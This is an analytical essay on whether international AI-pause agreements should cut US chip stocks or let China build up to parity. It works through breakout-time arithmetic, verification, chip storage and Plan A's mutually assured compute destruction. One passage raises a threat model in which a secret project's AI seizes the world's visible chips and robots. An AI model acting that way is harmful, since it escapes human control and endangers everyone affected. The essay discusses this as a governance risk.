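# Leveling down versus leveling up to reach parity in AI breakout capacity

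## Breakout capacity and the ways to make two states equal

Since about 2023, researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit development of the most advanced AI or halt it for some years. None is in force. Many would regulate compute, the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines one such proposal, Plan A, under which the United States and China would declare their chips, let inspectors count them, and stop frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040.

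The United States (the leading state) has far more chips than China (the lagging state), so if it broke an agreement between them, it could probably train a forbidden system much sooner than China could. Negotiators could remove that difference by leveling down, or cutting the leading state's chip stock until the two match. They could also level up by letting the lagging state add chips until it reaches an agreed level. Otherwise, they could compromise by putting both states somewhere in between, or leave the gap open.

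### Breakout, and the time to answer it

A breakout is an open or secret departure from an agreement in order to build an AI system that the agreement forbids. The word comes from nuclear policy, where breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. In AI, a state's breakout capacity is the resources it could use for the forbidden project, mainly its chips. Its breakout time is how long it would take to build the system once the project starts.

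The response window is the time the other side has to detect a breakout and respond effectively before it succeeds. For a pause in which the less advanced country cheats, Gan requires that the delay before detection plus the delay before a response takes effect be less than the time the cheater needs to reach its rival's frozen level. (Gan subtracts the response delay first and calls the remainder the "response window", but the test is the same.) The idea dates back at least to a 1989 US assessment of how to verify START, the nuclear arms treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union, which treated timely countermeasures as a separate matter from gathering information and from judging how much a violation would matter.

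Responses to a violation differ a lot in speed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two models of enforcement in the literature. In one, a violation leads to sanctions or goes to the UN Security Council, as with other treaties. In the other, signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Withholding a key might work within hours, while sanctions could take many months to work, if they work at all. A breakout time of half a year may therefore be ample under an agreement that uses keys but far too short under one that relies on sanctions.

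### Why chips, and what a chip count misses

Ideally, an agreement would limit AI systems by what they can do, but a system's abilities only show once it exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty with commentary, also favors that approach in principle but instead limits the number of operations, or single arithmetic steps, used in training. Its commentary notes that recent advances have come first and foremost from more compute. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024.

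Operations need chips, which inspectors can count. Few firms can make good ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that the best come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML has managed to build. Frontier training has also taken an average of 4.2 times more compute each year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A state without a large stock of chips therefore poses little breakout risk for now. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases its account of enforcement on the same idea, arguing that a control regime has to cover any place with enough capacity to violate an agreement.

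Still, a chip count leaves out a lot, including algorithms. Finke notes that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because better training data and methods would keep improving the models. The same chips could then do more, so a stock that was harmless when the parties signed may not stay harmless. Koopmanschap and Barten add that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more actors become able to violate the agreement. It is less clear whether algorithms favor one side, because methods spread quickly from the leading state to the lagging one (diffusion). The AI Futures Project says this happens through published papers, conversations with a rival's model, hired researchers and theft. It thinks diffusion is why the big companies in both countries stay within about a year of each other.

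The sources disagree about talent. McGuire holds that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and lags only in chips. The AI Futures Project suspects that the United States is ahead in algorithms, and doubts that talent could make up for missing chips, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its own model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in talent speeds progress only 25-fold, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times would make little difference. That result comes from a forecasting model rather than measurement, but it suggests why people who disagree about Chinese talent can still agree on counting chips.

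Electricity matters because a chip adds nothing to breakout capacity until it has a building and a power supply. An American data center takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, although Finke cites one frontier facility built in around four months. The United States and China are much closer in total data center capacity than in chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the United States at 56 gigawatts and China at over 24, or about 2.3 to 1. This smaller gap does not show that China could suddenly build up its AI capacity, because AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and an ordinary data center may not be able to cool them.

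The largest distortion probably comes from treating a country as a single laboratory. American chips are spread across many competing companies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one of its labs to match the Americans. The AI Futures Project gives China 15% of the world's advanced chips and supposes that Beijing pools two thirds of them in a national project, which would then have 10% of the world total. The leading American company would have 15 to 20%. A national gap of 5 to 1 would shrink to 2 to 1 or less between the projects in the race. A government set on a breakout could presumably commandeer chips from all its companies, so the national stock is best read as an upper limit on breakout capacity, and a centralized effort would come closer to that limit than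 a scattered one.

### The gap between the United States and China

Published estimates of the American advantage run from about 3 to 1 up to 12 to 1, largely because their authors count different things.

CSIS projected 14.3 million AI accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025, a ratio of roughly 3 to 1. This count treats all chips equally regardless of speed, and many of the Chinese ones are slow. About 1.9 million of China's chips are the H20 and similar models that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. By McGuire's figures, the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip in the same family, has more than six times the processing power of an H20. CSIS says that the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in numbers. Its count also leaves out smuggled chips and any foreign cloud services that Chinese companies use.

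Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 and Nvidia's newer B200 at about 2.5. Peak speed can overstate a chip's actual performance. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek concluded the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100.

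Estimates that account for performance mostly show a wider gap. The AI Futures Project gave the United States about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) define a country's compute as its stock of processors weighted by the effectiveness of each, and in April 2026 they put the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The newest estimate, from Dan Wang's November 2026 essay *America and China* in Freedom Frequency, is lower, giving the United States roughly seven times China's compute capacity.

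Wang mentions the number in passing, in an essay about how the two countries approach AI, so it would be weak support on its own. But a rough calculation from other estimates for about the end of 2025 gives a similar result. Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. That makes the world total about 20 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the United States hosted around 75% of high-performance AI compute in 2025, which would be about 15 million. For China, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies about 2 million in all. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is then 7.5 to 1.

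This ratio is only approximate. Varying just the number of smuggled chips across Epoch AI's range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, moves it from a little over 9 to 1 down to about 5 to 1. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Huawei's output is also uncertain. For 2025, Phillips-Robins and Tan contrast an official American estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips with an estimate of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. McGuire cites the same firm for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because Huawei lacked the memory to complete more.

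Chips can be counted by owner or by location, and location is probably better for measuring breakout capacity. A government can seize chips on its own soil, but it could hardly rely on servers that its companies rent abroad once the host country learned what they were for.

Yearly production is far more lopsided than the stock. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. The stock ratio is only 7 or 10 to 1, so the gap should widen unless China gets many more chips from abroad.

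### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows what such a gap means in days. Its inputs are round numbers, with both stocks smaller than the real ones. Suppose the leading state has 10 million H100-equivalents and the lagging state 1 million. Each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and the forbidden training run needs 10²⁸ operations, more than three thousand times what went into DeepSeek-V3. Then:

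breakout time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

The leading state's chips together perform 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. They finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The lagging state, with a tenth of the chips, needs about 289 days.

Suppose also that detection and response together take 90 days. The leading state then has ample time to deal with a breakout by the lagging state, while the lagging state would still be two months from acting when the leading state finished. Three ways of making them equal give these results:

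| Chips per state (H100-equivalents) | World total | Breakout time for each | Margin after 90 days of detection and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 million | 289 days | 199 days |
| 3 million | 6 million | 96 days | 6 days |
| 10 million | 20 million | 29 days | none (61 days too late) |

The world total starts at 11 million. Leveling down to 1 million each removes most of it, and leveling up to 10 million each nearly doubles it. Setting both states at 3 million cuts the total by almost half, even though the lagging state triples its stock.

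The two states are equal in every row, but in the last one neither could stop the other. Leveling up to 10 million takes 260 days of warning from the leading state and gives the lagging state no extra warning, because the leading state's breakout time stays at 29 days. Leveling down to 1 million gives the lagging state 260 more days of warning, and the leading state keeps its 289. Parity gives both states equal warning, but with these inputs the common level has to stay below about 3.2 million for that warning to be long enough.

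That threshold is the number of operations needed divided by the number one chip can perform in the time that detection and response take. If better algorithms halve the operations needed, the threshold halves to 1.6 million chips. If detection and response take 30 days instead of 90, it triples to about 9.6 million, and parity at nearly the leading state's present level would leave time to act. Faster detection can to that extent substitute for reducing the number of chips.

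The assumed speed per chip matters just as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, or about 10¹⁵ operations per chip per second. At that rate, every breakout time in the table shrinks by a factor of 2.5, and the threshold drops to about 1.3 million.

The example is alarmist in one respect, because it assumes that a country uses all its chips for a single run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half for research and training. Even if OpenAI used all of them, the run would take about 170 days. Huawei's data center at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation according to Cottier and Bye, and would need almost ten years. Colossus 2 in Tennessee,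 the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power and would need about 255 days. A 29-day breakout therefore requires taking chips from many owners and making many sites work as one, which is technically hard and hard to hide.

Other assumptions err in the opposite direction. The example assumes that neither state has hidden chips or adds new ones, and that the forbidden run starts from nothing, though a state might have lawfully done part of the work beforehand. Leaving out growth matters most. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If both states tripled theirs, the ratio would still be 10 to 1, but the lagging state's breakout time would fall from 289 days to 96, and the leading state's to under 10.

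### Equal stocks, equal times, equal rights

The example so far assumes that equal chip stocks give equal breakout times, which is true only if the two states are equal in every other respect. If a state's 1 million H100-equivalents are Ascend 910Cs, each counted as 0.76 of an H100, but the chips actually perform at 60% of an H100, breakout takes about 366 days instead of 289. Differences in training methods can matter more. Finke puts American models around 7 months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead let the United States train the forbidden system with half the operations, China would need twice as many chips to have the same breakout time. An American negotiator would struggle to win support for that at home, but a Chinese negotiator could fairly answer that equal stocks would let the United States break out twice as fast. A treaty would most likely specify stocks and leave the parties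 to argue about breakout times, because inspectors can count chips, whereas breakout times depend on estimates of methods that neither side will want to reveal.

A common ceiling is a single limit that applies to both states, whether or not either has reached it. It gives them an equal legal right to build from the first day, but their actual capacities may still differ. Under a common ceiling of 10 million chips, the leading state in the example gives up nothing, and the lagging state stays at 1 million until it can make or buy more. The breakout times are still 29 and 289 days. Under a ceiling of 3 million, the leading state scraps or locks away 7 million chips, and the breakout times become 96 and 289 days, a gap that remains until the lagging state catches up.

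How long that would take depends heavily on the leading state. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's, so for some years China might be unable to make much use of a right to build up. Imports could change that quickly. McGuire also considers a sale of three million H200s to China in a single year, which would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Since an H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, such a sale would take the lagging state in the example from the equivalent of 1 million H100s to 4 million. Its breakout time would fall from 289 days to 72, less than the 90 days needed for detection and response.

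## The case for cutting the leading state's chips

Leveling down is the only way to reach parity without shortening either state's warning time, since any common level above the lagging state's current one lets that state add chips. In the worked example, the lagging state has 1 million chips. If both states went down to 500,000, both would gain warning time, because a breakout would take 579 days instead of the 289 it takes with 1 million.

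An agreement needs a wide margin of time because algorithms keep improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 289 days shrink to 96 within a year, and about three weeks later they fall below the 90 needed for detection and response. If the two states started from 100,000 chips each, the margin would last a little over three years. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving on its own, and another jump of that size would cut 289 days to 40. A state that doubts it can stop research on algorithms therefore has reason to want both states to hold far fewer chips than today's calculation would allow.

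Agreements also end, as Scott Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) points out. The START treaties lasted a few decades before New START broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. When an AI agreement fails, the parties will race with whatever chips they have, so smaller stocks should mean a slower race. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the related argument that chips added during a pause would speed up the race afterward.

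The lagging state has a more immediate worry, because in the example it cannot respond to a breakout in time. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, quotes the scenario on why China would want a deal: "The more powerful AI gets, the scarier it will be to fall behind." Alexander adds that an enforced tie favors whoever is losing. Leveling down would produce that tie, at least in chips, as soon as inspectors confirmed the cut, whereas a high common ceiling would leave China exposed until its chip stock caught up.

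### What the 2025 draft agreement does with existing chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a long halt to AI development, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of older models beyond 10²³. Runs below 10²² would need no permission, but those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

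Its treatment of chips is much milder. Within 120 days, each state must bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into facilities that it has declared and opened to monitoring. It must also register the chips, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

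None of this reduces or even freezes the number of chips, because factories keep producing them under supervision. A council, initially the United States and China, may cap yearly production, but the cap is meant to allow for replacing old chips and "modest expansion". A state would have to switch off chips if inspectors could not verify what they were doing, and the council could make a violator surrender hardware. But a state that complied would keep all its chips, so the ratio of American to Chinese stocks would stay the same.

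The remaining chip stocks are very large relative to the training limits. At the speed assumed in the worked example, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. A country would need a year or more to reach that total only if it owned no more than about 80 chips. No plausible cut could enforce a training limit that low by itself. The draft depends on monitoring chip use, and a state that leveled down to 1 million chips would depend on it too, though it would have more time to react when monitoring failed.

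The draft acknowledges that existing chips might make breakout too quick, and it estimates that a country without those chips or the industry behind them might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. It still doesn't require destroying the chips. It argues that inspectors can track them and verify their use, and that the longer breakout time is not clearly worth losing the services they provide. Someone with less faith in inspectors could accept the rest of the draft and still want the chips cut.

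### Plan S and the chip supply chain

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which involves building many more data centers while the two governments control what companies do with them. It also outlines an alternative called Plan S, a worldwide halt to frontier training and to research on better algorithms. Existing data centers would keep running existing models, so Plan S would restrict how chips are used but leave chip stocks largely unchanged.

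*Executive summary* says the best version of Plan S would stop frontier AI from becoming more capable for several years while governments planned how to proceed, and then let development resume. It says even a well-run halt would probably collapse into another race within a decade or so. It says Plan S would be preferable to Plan A if the treaty looked stable and more capable AI systems would do little for safety research in its early years. In an online discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

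Dismantling the chip supply chain is one answer to the fear that a treaty would collapse, because the race could not restart at full speed if governments had closed the factories. Supporters suggest buying out the companies and paying people a premium to hand in chips. The industry is concentrated enough to make this conceivable. According to the commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, probably only two or three of its plants can make most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory these chips need. China's smaller industry would also have to close, or China would eventually overtake the leading state.

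The estimate of a decade or more applies only if the states also give up their existing chips. If each state kept 1 million, it could finish the example's training run in 289 days even if every chip factory shut. Closing factories has more effect over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years. If production stopped everywhere, both states' chips would wear out, and the two would reach parity near zero without having to agree on a number of chips.

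The discussion of *AI 2040* also produced a milder idea, Plan A*. Someone who worked on the scenario for months proposed keeping much of Plan A but not building out data centers. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let research on algorithms continue, on the theory that researchers with few chips make slow progress. An advantage of this approach is that chips are easier to police than ideas. The proposer guessed that it would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures, and a commenter ranked it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

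The guess of 15 to 30 years came from a comment, with no model behind it, and it assumes that scarce chips would slow research a great deal. If training requirements kept falling threefold a year, they would fall about 14-million-fold in 15 years, and no restriction on chips could offset that. Plan A* therefore depends on how much research slows when chips are scarce. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Another expected researchers to find a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, in which case a cut would help very little.

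Forethought leans toward a similar plan, which would ban new chip factories and new computing capacity and let capabilities grow slowly through software. It concedes that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that scaling up compute is probably the safer way to make AI more capable, because large models can do their reasoning in text that people can read. But it also argues that a world with few chips can add more later, though this takes time, while destroying valuable data centers once they exist would be very hard. This supports a low starting level whichever plan turns out to be right.

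Plan A* and Forethought's alternative would stop or slow growth. Neither they nor Plan S would fully level down, which requires cutting the American chip stock to match China's.

### How a state could give up chips, and get them back

Destruction is the most durable way to give up chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains rules that a program of cuts could use, though it includes no such program. Under these rules, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission.

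The simplest way to disable chips without destroying them is to cut the power and keep inspectors at the site to confirm that it stays off. Plan A uses a more elaborate method. As Forethought describes it, American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Forethought warns that a state planning to cheat might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism first. According to the draft agreement's commentary, written in late 2025, it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state, so an early cut would probably rely on shutting off the power and inspecting the sites.

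Under sealed storage, a state would take its chips out of service and hold them as insurance. Plan A includes such a reserve, which it calls cold storage. Forethought reports that the reserve preserves the shares countries held before the deal, 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If the deal failed and each side destroyed the other's working data centers, the ratio would return to 10 to 1. That would reassure an American government, but a Chinese government would notice that the old gap remained.

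Conversion would keep chips useful while making them worse at training. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could insist on slow network cables. They could also limit the chips' speed or numerical precision. These restrictions protect less once AI systems can do AI research themselves, because converted chips could still run those systems. According to the draft's commentary from August 2025, existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgment now looks doubtful.

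A rough calculation shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the leading state in the example keeps 1 million chips in normal use and gives up the other 9 million in one of five ways. The delays for rewiring and reinstalling are assumptions. The reinstalling delay is based on the frontier facility mentioned earlier, which took about four months to build.

| What happens to the other 9 million chips | Leading state's breakout time |
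|---|---|
| Switched off but left in their data centers | 29 days |
| Converted to run existing models only, with one month to undo | 56 days |
| Stored elsewhere, with four months to reinstall | 137 days |
| Destroyed, while factories make 13 million new chips a year | about 100 days |
| Destroyed, with no new chips | 289 days |

The figure of 13 million is roughly how many chips the world added in 2025, if the world's stock tripled that year to about 20 million. The fourth row assumes that the leading state seizes all of that output and installs it at once, so the true time would be longer. Even so, destroying nine tenths of a country's chips achieves little if the factories keep running and nobody controls where the new chips go.

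Switching chips off in place does not lengthen breakout time. It could still help, because on-site inspectors would know within hours if someone turned the power back on, and a response that took less than 29 days would then arrive in time. Storage works much better if the chips are kept far from any building with the power and cooling to run them. The leading state would probably want a cut it can undo if the other side cheats, while the lagging state gains lasting protection only from a cut that is slow to undo. Distant storage may be the best compromise, because it lets the leading state bring its chips back and still gives the lagging state more than 90 days to respond.

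### Lost services and the lead in algorithms

The obvious objection is that people use these chips. A Semafor critique of Plan A argues that today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, but only with more data centers. A deep cut would instead reduce the computing capacity available for those uses.

A halt to training would offset part of the loss by freeing the chips that companies now use for it. Epoch AI estimated that research and training take half of OpenAI's compute. If the same is true of the leading state, 5 million of its 10 million chips are serving users, and it could give up the rest without reducing services. A cut to 3 million chips would leave three fifths of the present capacity for users, and a cut to 1 million would leave one fifth. More efficient methods of running models could make up some of the difference, though the 2025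 draft agreement would restrict research on those too.

Conversion avoids most of the loss, but in the table it leaves only 56 days of warning. A negotiator who wants to keep the services therefore has to make up the missing time through faster detection and response. Whether a deep cut is justified then depends mainly on how likely an AI catastrophe seems. The draft agreement treats even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and to anyone who agrees, slower or scarcer chatbots are a small sacrifice. However, Astral Codex Ten argues that delaying AI for decades would also prolong other dangers that AI might help with, such as engineered pandemics.

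Another objection is that equal chips would still leave China behind in algorithms. If the compute needed for training falls threefold a year, the American lead of about seven months means China would need about 1.9 times as much compute for the same run. With 1 million chips each, the United States could then finish the forbidden run in about 152 days and China in 289.

The lead might also last, because the draft agreement forbids states to publish or share prohibited research. That would close some of the channels Chinese companies now use to catch up. Plan A would instead make algorithms public, which, as Forethought notes, would let China catch up. Publication would also give the same methods to any hidden project.

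Even if the lead lasts, the cut would give China enough warning. Before the cut, the United States has a combined advantage in chips and algorithms of about 19 to 1 and could complete a breakout in 15 days. Afterward, the advantage is 1.9 to 1 and a breakout would take 152 days, longer than the 90 days China needs to detect it and respond.

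## The case for letting the lagging state build up

Leveling up would let the United States keep every chip it has. In the worked example, the leading state stays at 10 million H100-equivalents while the lagging state adds 9 million. The leading state would have to stop adding chips, or add them more slowly than its rival, for the two stocks to become equal. That is a real sacrifice, given that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Still, companies would probably accept a limit on expansion more readily than an order to scrap data centers they have paid for.

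The lagging state can reach parity through a deep cut or a buildup, but only the buildup also gives it ten times as many chips to use. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Their argument counts against freezing both stocks at 10 to 1. It doesn't favor leveling up over leveling down, since both end in parity, but it suggests that China could tolerate a few more years behind if the agreement let it catch up.

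The benefits of AI could also keep growing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, even AI frozen at its 2026 abilities would change the world about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years. Most of that change would come from running existing models for more people and more tasks, which takes chips. Safety research may also need chips. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could work out in a decade how to make very capable AI share human values, but a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years.

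A large declared stock also makes a small hidden one less important. A secret project with 100,000 chips has a tenth of the computing power of a state with 1 million, but only a hundredth if the state has 10 million. In the online discussion of its scenario, the AI Futures Project used this argument against dismantling the chip industry. Another participant replied that a secret project might build a smarter AI and use it to take over some of the world's visible chips and robots, which would be harder if there were few of either.

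### Plan A, step by step

The most detailed proposal for a buildup is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the agreement delays it until 2040.

In *Executive summary*, an American president proposes joint regulation to China in the late 2020s. Each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiators work out the rest. Data centers can keep running existing models.

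The two governments then take joint control of new chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, they tell designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and manufacturers such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC, to supply only licensed customers, and both countries send auditors to check. Officials also trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers, where the other side's auditors can see how they are used. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to prepare.

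Training resumes in the early 2030s. Existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, still build and sell the models, but the two governments limit how capable the models can be and raise the limit together. Companies must publish their research, including model designs and training methods, but can keep the trained models private. Each country regulates its own companies. Other countries join later in return for access to the AI, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth.

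Plan A would build many more chips even if China's wishes didn't matter. The AI Futures Project would rather make AI more capable by adding chips than by improving algorithms, because algorithms leak more easily to hidden projects. It expects companies to spend less on algorithms if they have to give the results away. However, one member of the project conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

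In this scenario, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at systems that match the best human experts. Companies run huge numbers of these systems to do safety research and most other work. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a dividend. Astral Codex Ten puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for very large falls in prices. Those figures depend on forecasts about AI systems and robots that nobody has built, so they are much weaker evidence for a buildup than the ordinary uses of today's models.

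Around 2040, if researchers are confident that they have solved the safety problem, governments give AI control over a few critical matters such as nuclear weapons, and development restarts. The date is flexible, and the pause could continue indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved. The plan's creators put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it happens, the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15%.

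### Catching up without a parity rule

Plan A does not require the United States and China to have equal numbers of chips. It does aim to let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier, but Kokotajlo means in the quality of their AI, and he expects this to follow from slower progress and published research.

In Forethought's scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China has 20% and everyone else has 45%. The American advantage over China shrinks from 10 to 1 before the agreement to 1.75 to 1. If this takes ten years, China's stock has to grow about 19% a year faster than America's. Both countries build a great deal, but the United States builds more slowly. These shares describe how one scenario turns out, so China could not cite them as an entitlement.

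China might gain some ground without any agreement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's present share of AI compute at about 11%, measured by power consumption, and assumes it will rise to about 15% by 2031. The United States would then have a bit less than 70%, nearly five times as much. China would presumably judge an offer against that future rather than its present position. A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion thought China would insist on matching American models, or at least on "the right to build up to parity". The project responded about hidden projects but did not say whether Plan A would grant such a right.

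China also may not want an agreement like this at all. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control. Plan A would expose sensitive research, limit military development and weaken the Communist Party's control. More chips would not make up for those losses if the leaders value control most.

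In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that China's leaders may not believe they are losing, because the American lead in AI models is perhaps eight months and China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The AI Futures Project accepted that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but replied that the United States would be more interested in one if China were catching up. That is reasonable, but both governments have to want the agreement at the same time, and a change in the race that persuades one may discourage the other.

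### Mutually assured compute destruction

If an agreement fails after a long buildup, both states will have far more chips than when they signed it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. To address this, Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's newly built computing capacity. This is meant to return both to roughly the compute they had before the agreement.

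The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Either government could then destroy the other's data centers without attacking its homeland, which should make a war less likely. Each could also withhold the "continue" messages that the other's chips need. Both would still have their reserves in cold storage. When a reader pointed out that Mongolia's grid supplies only about 2 gigawatts, the AI Futures Project answered that companies would build new power plants along with the data centers.

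The idea resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed as an equivalent of nuclear deterrence. In their version, states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. Under Plan A, both states would go further and agree to build their data centers where the other can destroy them.

In the worked example, an arrangement like this could make a high common level workable. A breakout takes 29 days, so a government that could shut down its rival's 10 million chips within a day would have 28 days to detect the violation. But that margin disappears if stocks keep growing. Forethought calculates that compute in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033, and a billion chips would finish the same run in about seven hours.

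Forethought doubts that the destruction would happen in time. A violator could tamper with the monitoring, then copy its new models and algorithms to another location before losing its data centers. It might also fly in troops to guard the buildings. Banning each country's military from the area around its own data centers would help. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centers within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could stop it alone, and each would have to trust the other to act.

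Even a government that could destroy the data centers might decide not to. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here, the same fear might keep China from enforcing the agreement if the United States broke it. Carrying out the threat would also weaken China's relative position, taking it from about half of America's compute to a tenth by Forethought's figures. The governments would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Forethought suggests eventually letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but no human could then catch a false alarm before the attack.

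Plan A is also a weak way to give the lagging state parity, because China's larger share lasts only as long as the agreement does. Equal reserves in cold storage would fix that, but the United States would then have to give up its fallback advantage, which is probably one of its main reasons for accepting a buildup.

1a3orn's main objection is that each government would give its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy. Leaders would be exchanging a vague risk from AI for a definite one, and a rival could use this power for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips, and American politicians who foresaw this would refuse to sign. China might also worry about an unstable American president.

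Disputes over what counts as a violation make this worse. As 1a3orn points out, radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree over whether a training method is dangerous. In the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping settle one such disagreement by bargaining, threatening and yelling over the phone. Plan A offers no formal procedure for settling these disputes before one side resorts to destruction.

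The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. It said open research backed by the threat of destruction would still be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. The reply doesn't address the problem of unequal dependence, because 1a3orn raised it only afterward.

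In a longer interview excerpt that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, when officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact and worked out details as they went. The comparison gives some idea of how governments might manage without formal procedures. It is encouraging about routine disagreements but less so about long agreements, since the two countries had a common enemy and fell out soon after defeating it.

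A buildup should make the two sides' dependence on chips less unequal over time. The United States has far more chips now, so it probably has more to lose if both sides' chips stop working. As China adds chips and its businesses come to rely on them, its losses would grow too. The threat would be most lopsided in the agreement's early years, when the parties also have the least experience settling disputes.

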